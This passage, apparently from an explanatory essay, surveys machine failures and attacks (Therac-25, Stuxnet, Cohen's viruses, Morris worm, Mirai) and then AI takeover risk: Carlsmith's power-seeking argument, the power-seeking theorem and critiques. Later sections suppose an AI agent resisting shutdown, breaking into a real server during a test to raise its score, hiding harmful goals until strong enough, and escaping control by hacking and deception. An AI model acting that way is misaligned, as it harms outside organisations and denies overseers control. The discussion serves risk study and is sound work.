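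In the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, a minicomputer set the beam, moved the turntable and checked that the two matched. The previous model, the Therac-20, had interlocks, separate circuits and mechanical devices that kept the beam off when something was wrong. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that eleven machines went into use and that they gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

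| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later |
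| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April, already terminally ill |

Investigators traced the last three accidents to two programming errors. In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the program ignored changes. If the operator finished the correction within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the correct treatment. Only a practised typist was fast enough to cause the fault, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until the hospital's physicist told them to type faster.

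The 1987 error involved a counter that the program increased by one on each pass through its set-up routine. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold numbers up to 255 and then returned to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. In Yakima, the operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant for using a lamp to line up the patient.

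The software error that killed two people in Tyler, Texas, was also in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, that machine blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived, then ran normally for months. After the Tyler deaths, a physicist at the university found that the students' unusual ways of correcting their typing were triggering the error. The interlocks had kept the beam off every time, so the error had been only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself.

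A machine can also do this kind of harm without a programming error. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* describes an accident at a Spanish hospital in December 1990. A transistor short-circuited in a radiation machine, and a technician restored the beam by adjusting every electron setting to the maximum energy. A dial on the control panel showed the maximum whatever the staff selected, but they assumed it was stuck. In ten days they treated 27 patients, of whom 15 died from the overexposure, five times as many as died from the Therac-25's overdoses. Interlocks can also fail. In Poland in 2001, a faulty fuse and a broken diode in the safety circuit together led to overdoses for five patients.

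Nobody had loaded a new program into the Therac-25, and its errors would have been just as deadly in a fixed-function chip that could never run anything else. A single shorted transistor did more harm. Software did contribute by making people overconfident. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. Leveson (2017) points out in *The Therac-25* that engineers could test the older electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove design errors before anyone used them. They can't do that with most software because there are far too many possible situations to test.

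In February 1987, AECL announced fixes for both errors. It also added hardware that would work whatever the program did, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable's position.

### Stuxnet

The Therac-25 ran its maker's program, whereas Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, changed what other people's machines did. It copied itself from computer to computer in search of a particular kind of industrial controller, a small computer that runs factory equipment. Where it found the right set-up, it altered the speed of motors and hid the change from the operators.

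Stuxnet's likely target was Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to separate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the program in on a removable drive without knowing it.

The best public evidence that Stuxnet caused damage comes from international inspectors' reports. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, after a peak of 8,692 installed. They call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. Up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges break each year, which would account for nearly 900 a year without sabotage. But the losses came within a few months and were concentrated in one section of the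 plant, which ordinary wear doesn't easily explain. Iran's president also said that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

Stuxnet had a modest effect on Iran's nuclear programme. According to a later report from the same institute, quoted in the Iran Times, it delayed the plant's expansion but did not stop enriched uranium from accumulating.

Saboteurs have damaged the same programme with much simpler devices. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with electrical equipment Iran bought from Turkey for a pilot plant at Natanz, though the damage was limited. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. A bomb, which has only one function,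 can do at least as much damage as Stuxnet did.

Stuxnet made the plant's own controllers break its centrifuges, which the bomb couldn't do. The controllers were programmable, so the saboteurs only needed to give them new instructions. If the controllers had been fixed circuits, the saboteurs would have had to replace them inside the plant or swap them before delivery. Stuxnet also spread far beyond Iran, because it had to copy itself widely to have a chance of reaching an isolated plant. Most of the other computers it reached had no centrifuges attached for it to break.

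### Cohen's experiments with viruses

Fred Cohen had worked out how programs spread like this more than 25 years earlier, as a graduate student. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can alter other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. If Ann's calendar program carries a virus and Ben runs the program, the virus gets Ben's permissions. It can then infect Ben's programs, and later the programs of anyone who runs Ben's.

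Cohen thought of the first virus on November 3, 1983, and wrote it in eight hours. With the administrators' permission, he put it in a new graphics program and announced the program on the bulletin board of a shared computer. He took precautions to contain the virus, and it did no damage. In each of five trials, the virus gave him full control of the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. It spread even to users who knew about the trial. The administrators responded by banning all further security experiments.

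The virus could spread without exploiting a bug because the system let a program do whatever the person running it could do, and people ran programs that others offered them. In 1984 Cohen tried another virus on a system with military-style rules, which prevent secrets from passing to users with a lower clearance. The rules allowed information to pass to users with a higher clearance, so the virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking them.

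Later measurements on two systems showed that a few sociable users accounted for most of the sharing. Cohen concluded that protecting those users would greatly slow a virus. System administrators were a particular weakness because they tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them.

### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen also proved that no program can pick out every virus without error. If someone had a supposedly perfect detector, D, they could write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D reports that it is not a virus. D would be wrong in either case, because the program infects nothing if D labels it a virus and infects other programs if D doesn't.

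Like the proof that harm is undecidable, this result doesn't rule out deciding particular cases. Anyone who has a sample of a virus can write a detector for it. Someone else can then change the virus to escape the detector, and Cohen expected the two sides to keep adapting to each other. He suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms in exchange for catching most infections.

Watching what programs do doesn't remove the difficulty, because infection isn't always harmful. Cohen describes a virus that asks permission and then compresses the programs it infects, which he thought could save more than half their space. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, also counts as a virus under his definition if it compiles a new version of itself. A detector for harmful viruses would have to identify harm as well as copying.

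### What lets a virus spread

Cohen traced the spread of viruses to three features of ordinary computer systems: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and a recipient's computer can treat any information as a program. The last feature, which he called general interpretation, connects viruses to universality, because a universal machine reads its programs as data.

Removing any of these features limits the spread. A computer that accepts nothing from outside can't catch a virus, but it can't benefit from anyone else's work either. Limiting how far information can be passed on keeps an infection within a few steps of its source. A system can't be infected if nobody can change its programs and it never uses incoming information to determine its actions. Cohen's example is a system that can only display files.

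If the greenhouse controller's program were in permanent memory and a thermometer were its only input, no sequence of temperatures could infect it. It would still use the readings to make decisions, so it is less restricted than Cohen's example, but it could not treat a reading as a new instruction. If the owner adds an internet connection so that the manufacturer can install updates, someone else may find a way to install their own software.

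Cohen left open what happens in systems that are more flexible than a file display but not fully general. Infection there depends on which operations the system allows, and spreading doesn't strictly require universality. If every machine in a network obeyed only two instructions, "send this message to every address you know" and "stop", none of them could add two numbers, yet one message could flood the network, much as chain letters spread. If the machines were universal, the message could also make them do anything else they were able to do.

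### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the internet by itself. Such programs are called worms, and Cohen distinguishes them from viruses because worms travel as complete programs instead of attaching themselves to other programs. Researchers at Xerox had already experimented with worms on a network, and one of the worms had accidentally disabled machines.

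The Morris worm entered computers through flaws in their network software and by guessing weak passwords. It didn't delete files or steal secrets. It was supposed to stop if it found a copy already running on a computer, but one time in seven it continued anyway, so copies accumulated until they used up all the computer's processing time. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, though this was little more than a guess. Universities and laboratories disconnected themselves from the network and spent days removing the worm. Estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

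The worm could act only on processors and network connections, which explains why it wasted people's time and money but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. The damage was large because the computers were networked. On a single isolated computer, the same program would have disrupted one person's work for an afternoon.

The worm also ran on only two families of computer. The other computers on the internet were just as general-purpose, but they used different machine instructions or lacked the flaws that the worm exploited.

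Fixed-function devices had already caused a more widespread failure than the Morris worm. On November 9, 1965, a protective relay at a power station in Ontario, set to trip at too low a level, disconnected a heavily loaded line. The power it had carried shifted to other lines, which overloaded and disconnected in turn, and within minutes about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States had no electricity. The failure spread through the grid without any program copying itself. But the relay was a switch that could only disconnect a line, whereas Morris could have made his worm delete the owner's files on every computer it reached.

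### Can a computer refuse only the harmful programs?

If the danger lies in what people load, an obvious remedy is a computer that won't run harmful programs, but the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build one. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference, Doctorow (2011) explained that lawmakers expect otherwise because a government can ban hands-free phones in cars and the cars still work. It seems just as reasonable to ask for a computer that runs everything except programs for copying films or for making dangerous organisms with laboratory equipment, but a manufacturer can't leave out a program as it would a car part.

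According to Doctorow, companies that claim to sell a simple "appliance" sell "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". The computer could still run every program, but hidden software stops its owner from choosing which ones to run. One of his examples is Sony, which put such software on six million music CDs. The software hid itself and shut down programs that tried to read the sound files.

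Doctorow is right that no filter can perfectly separate harmful programs from harmless ones, as the theorems on harm and viruses imply. But a manufacturer can do without a perfect filter by allowing only approved programs. Doctorow mentions the Nintendo 3DS, a games console that checks whether anyone has altered its built-in software and disables itself if so. A console like this blocks most harmful programs, though it also blocks a great many harmless ones, which its owner may resent.

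Doctorow mainly objects that somebody other than the owner makes the list. He gives the disturbing case of a Pennsylvania school district that used hidden software on pupils' laptops to photograph them at home. This is a good reason to dislike locked devices, but it doesn't show that locks fail to prevent harm. His claim that bans on particular programs will be wholly ineffective, as they were against illegal copying, seems too strong. Copying a film needs only one person to break the lock and share the result, but an attacker who wants to take over a million devices has to get past the lock on each of them.

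Locks have weaknesses. Hobbyists eventually found ways around the checks on the 3DS. An approved program may also run other programs, as a web browser does. Cohen noticed this problem in the 1980s. He pointed out that a virus can spread among the programs people write in the language Basic, even if the interpreter that runs them is fixed and can't be infected.

Single-purpose devices are a clearer exception to Doctorow's argument, and he gives the best example. The maker of a traditional radio fixes its frequencies in the hardware, so nobody can make a baby monitor interfere with air traffic control by flipping a switch. A software-defined radio can change from a baby monitor to an air traffic control radio by loading a new program. Doctorow reports that the American regulator asked whether such radios should contain locked computers.

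A manufacturer could also solder in a filter that blocks the frequencies pilots use. The radio could then run any program, and nobody would have to judge which ones were safe, because none could reach those frequencies through that transmitter. The Therac-20's interlocks worked on the same principle. This is easiest when the harmful output is physically distinct, like a radio frequency or an excessive pulse of radiation. A filter can't separate fraudulent payments from honest ones this way, because they don't differ in voltage.

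### Giving a machine a new job

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over several hundred thousand home cameras, video recorders and internet routers, mostly by trying their factory-set passwords. Owners had bought each device for one purpose, but Mirai used them all to flood chosen targets with internet traffic. That October, an attack of this kind on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, left many people unable to reach Twitter or Netflix for hours.

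The general-purpose computers inside the cameras did matter here, because an old closed-circuit camera wired directly to a screen could not have taken part. Manufacturers used these computers because they were cheap and easy to update, and anyone who could load a program could decide what the cameras did. None of the cameras needed to be intelligent or individually powerful.

A reprogrammed computer can use only the equipment the machine already has. Someone who took over the greenhouse controller could overheat the tomatoes or, if the controller had an internet connection, add a little traffic to an attack like the one on Dyn. Someone who took over the Therac-25's computer could have killed patients with its radiation beam.

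## Which further properties would make a machine catastrophically dangerous?

To cause a catastrophe without an attacker directing it, a machine would have to work out what to do, have the means to do it, and act before anyone could stop it. Universality provides none of this, but several other properties do, and most of them are fairly harmless until a machine also has the rest.

### Adding one property at a time

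The worst the greenhouse controller can do is start a fire. Suppose its owner upgrades it in stages, beginning with a much larger computer and a program that can write software, explain chemistry and run a business as well as an expert. This makes it little more dangerous, because the program still has only a thermometer for input and a heater and a vent for output. Its competence starts to matter if the owner adds a keyboard and a screen, because people can then act on its advice.

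Next, the owner adds a learned model of the world, which lets the program predict the results of its actions. A narrow model might predict that opening the vent for ten minutes will cool the air by two degrees. A broad one would also cover the owner, the electricity bill and the switch on the wall. Predictions alone don't control anything. DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, predicts where a storm will go but doesn't affect it.

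Speed matters relative to how quickly people notice a problem and respond. The controller makes one decision a minute, so if its owner visits once a day, it makes 1,440 between visits. A program making a million decisions a second would make more than 86 billion in that time. A gardener has hours to notice wilting tomatoes, but nobody could have interrupted the Therac-25 radiation machine when it delivered one of its fatal overdoses in under a second.

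Planning makes the broad model more dangerous. A planning program compares sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted result best meets a goal. Suppose the goal is a large harvest in October, and the model predicts that the owner will switch off the system in August to save money. The best plan may then include preventing the shutdown, even though nobody told the program to protect itself. If the program controlled only a heater and a vent, it could do little to prevent the shutdown, except perhaps keep July's bill low enough to avoid the owner's attention.

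How much damage a machine can do with a bad plan depends on what it can control. A machine that controls one heater can ruin a crop, and one that controls a country's power stations could cut off hospitals and water. An internet connection alone may give a machine considerable control. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

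The last property is the program's ability to copy itself to other computers, or to keep running in some other way when people try to stop it. Without this ability, people can end the danger by switching off the computer in time. Once the program has copied itself, they would have to find every copy. Genewein and colleagues note that a digital system can restart from a backup, so one surviving copy could be enough to bring the program back.

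The table applies these properties to machines from earlier sections, to AlphaGo (DeepMind's program for the board game Go), and to some imaginary systems.

| Machine | Competent at most tasks | Model of the world | Acts faster than people can respond | Plans towards goals | Reach | Copies itself or resists stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse controller | No | No | Sometimes | No | One heater and one vent | No |
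| Therac-25 | No | No | Yes | No | One patient at a time | No |
| AlphaGo | No | The board only | Yes | Yes | Moves in a game | No |
| Hurricane model | No | Weather only | Takes no action | No | People who act on its forecasts | No |
| Morris worm | No | No | Yes | No | About 6,000 computers | Yes |
| AI agents in a security test with accidental internet access | Many tasks, unevenly | Broad | Yes | Yes | Outside systems, through the internet | People start the copies |
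| Isolated superintelligence that answers questions | Yes | Broad | Takes no direct action | Perhaps | People who act on its answers | No |
| Superintelligent agent with internet access | Yes | Broad | Yes | Yes | Networks, money and people | Probably able to |

All the real machines in the table run on general-purpose computers, so a column for universality would hardly distinguish them. The Morris worm copied itself very effectively but had no plan for the computers it reached. AlphaGo can plan only in Go, where it plans far better than any person.

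### Copying a program and building a machine

A program that copies itself needs an existing computer to run the copy. A machine that could also build the computer would depend much less on people. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. Arthur Burks completed the work after von Neumann's death and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

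Von Neumann's universal constructor does for building what a universal Turing machine does for computing. Given a description of any machine made from a fixed set of parts, it assembles that machine. Building itself seems to raise a difficulty, because a complete description of the machine would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution was to leave the description out of itself and use it twice:

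1. A building unit reads the description and assembles the machine it describes.
2. A copying unit duplicates the description, symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
3. A supervising unit runs the other two in turn and attaches the duplicate to the new machine.

If the description covers these three units, the result is a second constructor with its own copy of the description. Living cells use DNA similarly, following its instructions to make proteins and also copying it.

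Von Neumann's detailed version of a self-reproducing machine runs on an endless grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. The machine builds by changing the states of nearby cells, so it doesn't have to obtain materials or make parts fit. In an earlier version, he imagined a machine floating among spare parts, which also assumes a supply of parts.

A machine that can run any program can't necessarily build what it designs. With unlimited memory and the right program, a greenhouse controller could design a second controller, including every transistor, but it can't make chips by operating heaters and vents. If it also had a robot arm, it would still need a supply of finished chips, and a modern chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars and depends on suppliers in many countries.

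Software can spread across the billions of computers people have already built, but it would still depend on those computers, on electricity and on whoever maintains them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a rogue AI without good robots could pay people to do physical work, influence leaders or break into critical infrastructure. As long as it needed people to keep the power on, it would have a practical reason not to kill them, though it could still benefit from controlling them.

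### Three published lists

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, names three properties of the systems he considers most worrying:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
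- **Strategic awareness:** the model is good enough to predict, about as well as people can, what would follow from gaining more computing power or from stopping people who tried to turn it off.

A thermostat has none of these properties. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in this sense unless it chooses its words to bring about some outcome. When Carlsmith wrote this, he thought existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That is no longer a safe assumption, since AI agents now carry out long tasks by making plans and revising them.

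Carlsmith emphasises planning because a capable system that sought power might devise ways to evade people's efforts to contain it. Radioactive contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup. A system that didn't seek power could still do great harm, though Carlsmith thinks people would be much more likely to notice and contain it before it threatened everyone.

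These properties form only the first of six premises in his argument:

1. People will be able to build such systems, at an affordable cost, by 2070.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do and still look attractive.
4. Some systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
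5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises would hold at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He called the estimate subjective and unstable. He thought the first premise alone was about 65 per cent likely, but the overall estimate is much lower because much else has to happen after somebody builds a dangerous kind of machine.

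In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy "highly risky" and argues that nobody should build them until someone can guarantee that they are secure. A program that bids in auctions without supervision, by contrast, is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. Aguirre argues that "Tool AI", which stays under its users' control, could instead provide almost everything people want from AI.

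Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. Agency increases with a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and what they call its affordances, the range of actions open to it. Lowering any of these should make the system safer. A developer could limit the system's knowledge to one field, restrict its actions, let it plan only a short way ahead, or have a second AI check each action before it happens.

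The lists differ on whether a dangerous system must be general. A system that was superb at hacking and persuasion but hopeless at everything else would meet Carlsmith's test for capability, which he explicitly says doesn't require superintelligence, but it would fall outside Aguirre's overlap. Carlsmith's test seems the better guide to danger here, because an attacker doesn't need unrelated skills. Generality does make it harder to foresee what a system might do, which is a good reason to regulate generality.

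They also differ on whether agency requires reach, meaning the ability to act on the world. Carlsmith deliberately leaves it out, so a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent. Bengio and colleagues include it, and give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but, they write, cannot act on the world at all. That isn't quite right, because the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby had the condition and dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. He depended on an assistant willing to write down the letters, and an AI confined to a text screen would likewise depend on its readers.

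### When a person supplies the goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no agency. It would form theories that explain its data and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but it would have no goals to pursue in the world. Its forecasts could still change events, since a prediction that a candidate will win may influence voters. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system answer as though it didn't exist or its answers had no effect. Scientists could use it to choose experiments, and developers could use it to block an agent's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm was too high.

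They acknowledge that a user could turn this system into an agent. The user would ask how to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The AI would supply only knowledge and reasoning, but the person and the AI together would have goals, plans and reach.

A single answer from an AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it gave a dangerous group the one thing it lacked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and the intention to kill large numbers of people. It tried to spread anthrax in 1993 but killed nobody, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. The cult lacked the technical skill to kill on the scale it intended, and an AI could supply that skill without having any goals of its own.

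A machine therefore doesn't need to be an agent to contribute to a catastrophe. Human control still makes a difference, because a person may hesitate, make mistakes or confide in someone who calls the police, and the victims' defenders can use AI too. A machine's agency matters most for catastrophes that no person wants.

### Searching inside a computer and steering the world

People use "optimising" both for a program that looks for a good answer and for a machine that pushes the world towards some result. The AI researcher Abram Demski calls the first "selection" and the second "control" in *Selection vs Control* (2019).

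Selection means trying options, scoring them and keeping the best. A program that tests a million greenhouse designs in simulation and prints the best one is selecting. The bad designs waste only time, because nobody builds them. Control means acting in a situation that nobody can rerun. A heat-seeking missile follows one path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

A thermostat controls a room without selecting anything. A chess program both selects and controls, because it considers a huge number of moves in its memory but can make only one on the board. Demski writes that the best way we know to make a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. But the search can only examine a model. If a greenhouse controller's model doesn't include a jammed vent, the plan with the highest score may fail completely.

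This distinction separates Levin's universal search, which runs every possible program side by side, from an agent. Without outside connections, the search could run forever with no effect except using electricity. Its results become dangerous when somebody acts on them or connects a program it has found to actuators.

A machine without internal search isn't necessarily safe, though. Demski orders examples from a bottle cap through a thermostat, a plant and a missile to a chess program, and suspects that things become "agent-like" before explicit search begins. A plant grows around obstacles towards light without comparing plans. A machine that controlled the world in this way might steer it strongly towards a harmful outcome, although it wouldn't reason its way to deception.

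Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system only by its behaviour, as a part of the world that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements towards a small set of target arrangements, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a team of builders in a closed area with materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day.

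Flint also gives a small program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

The first step gives 1.004, and later steps approach 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 2 while the program is running, later guesses approach 1.41421 again. If someone changes it to 50, the next guess is about −450, and the numbers then grow without limit, so Flint's suggestion that any starting number will do is too broad. Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every optimising system has some boundary beyond which it can't recover.

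The greenhouse controller fits the definition in a small way. If somebody leaves the door open and the air cools, the heater comes on, but if somebody unplugs the heater, the controller can do nothing. A ball rolling into a valley also fits, and a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. The definition therefore covers many harmless things, but it provides two measures for a dangerous one: how many kinds of interference it can overcome, and whether they include people trying to switch it off.

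### The power-seeking theorem

Many writers on AI risk expect a capable planner to resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it can't achieve much while it is off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for agents that always choose the best action for the rewards they receive.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it must choose between keeping a greenhouse warm for ever and keeping it cool for ever. The three outcomes earn 3, 2 and 1 points a day in some order, so there are six ways to assign the points.

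| Off | Warm | Cool | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six because it leads to two of the three outcomes, even though the machine gets no reward for survival itself. If a running machine had 999 outcomes available, staying on would be best in 999 cases out of 1,000.

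The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that swapping some states of the world for others turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If we shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, the larger set will be the best destination in at least as many shuffles as the smaller set. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger set can never lose.

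"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power, roughly, as the average reward an agent could obtain from a given position across many possible reward schemes. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that is off for good gets 1/2 on average. A machine that can still choose between two outcomes gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so by this measure staying on brings more power than switching off.

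The result also applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. Under most reward schemes, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does better by not dying immediately, because it can then reach many more situations. Most of these schemes are unrelated to the game's normal score.

The theorem assumes a perfect agent in a finite world that it can observe completely. Trained systems are seldom perfect, and they see only part of the world. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to such systems, but they don't prove it. They also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The greenhouse controller's program lies outside the theorem because it follows fixed rules and never chooses between futures.

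### Why random goals are a poor guide

Developers choose rewards deliberately rather than shuffling them, so a designer who wants a machine to accept being switched off can give "off" the most points, as in the top two rows of the table. This is easy with three outcomes but much harder in the real world, where a designer can't list every outcome and a trained system may learn a different goal from the one intended.

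The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that the argument is weak even if a superintelligence's desires are random. He imagines drawing them at random from all possible desires and asks what a perfectly rational agent would do. In a single decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, he finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and make choices that allow more choices later.

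The last of these resembles Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes, nine of the ten possible plans begin by waiting, so an agent that is equally likely to favour any plan will probably wait on the first day.

But a preference for keeping options open can work against survival. Gallow replaces the prizes with Russian roulette. At each turn, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game lasts at most ten turns, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would therefore probably risk its life on the first turn.

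Gallow also points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but becoming a billionaire would take so much time that he doesn't try. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad likewise distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will seek it. A machine whose only goal was to fetch milk quickly would have no reason to take over the dairy industry first.

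Another objection is that the machine's rewards in the warm-and-cool example depend only on where it ends up. Gallow argues that a real agent might also care about how it gets there. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to overpower humanity.

These objections show that the theorem can't predict what a particular machine will do, but they don't show that capable machines won't seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the arguments of Gallow and Thorstad as mainly negative for this reason. It also says that a general tendency to seek power would lead to catastrophe only if developers couldn't reliably remove it before release and the agents sought power in ways that were disastrous for people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to exterminate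 anyone, just as states compete for power without obliterating every rival.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's criticism and concludes that the argument needs more specific assumptions, including some about how the systems work. That seems right, and one place to look for such assumptions is the training of current AI agents. Developers reward agents for finishing long tasks, and an agent stopped halfway usually doesn't finish. An agent trained this way may learn to avoid interruption or get around obstacles for reasons unrelated to random desires. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

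### A test with an accidental internet connection

Such experiments carry their own risks. Suppose a company tests whether its AI agents can break into computers. The testers tell the agents that every system they can reach is simulated, but a configuration error has given them access to the internet. An agent trained to get high scores breaks into another organisation's server because the information there would help it score higher.

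The agent enters the server as a means to a narrow aim. This is the structure that Carlsmith describes, though it falls far short of seeking power over humanity. If the company ran hundreds of copies of the agent, they could try hundreds of routes at once.

The configuration error changed what the agent could reach, but not its training or abilities. In a properly isolated test, the same behaviour would have affected only the testers' own computers. The testers' false statement also made the agent's model of its situation less accurate.

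Giving an agent accurate information might not be enough to make it safe. Its model of the world predicts what a plan will do, and its goal determines which of those results affect its choice. An agent could correctly predict that a break-in would harm strangers and still choose it if its training had rewarded high scores and never penalised the harm.

If the break-in does little damage, safeguards or good training may have limited it, or the agent may have lacked the skill to do more. As Bengio and colleagues explain, good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a stronger one, because an AI with harmful goals that was still weaker than people would have reason to hide those goals until it could succeed.

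They also expect the danger to grow with computing power. More capable agents would be more likely to escape human control, because escaping takes skills such as hacking and deception, and they could do more damage afterwards. As models improve, their limited ability therefore offers less protection, and the danger grows unless safeguards and training improve enough to compensate.
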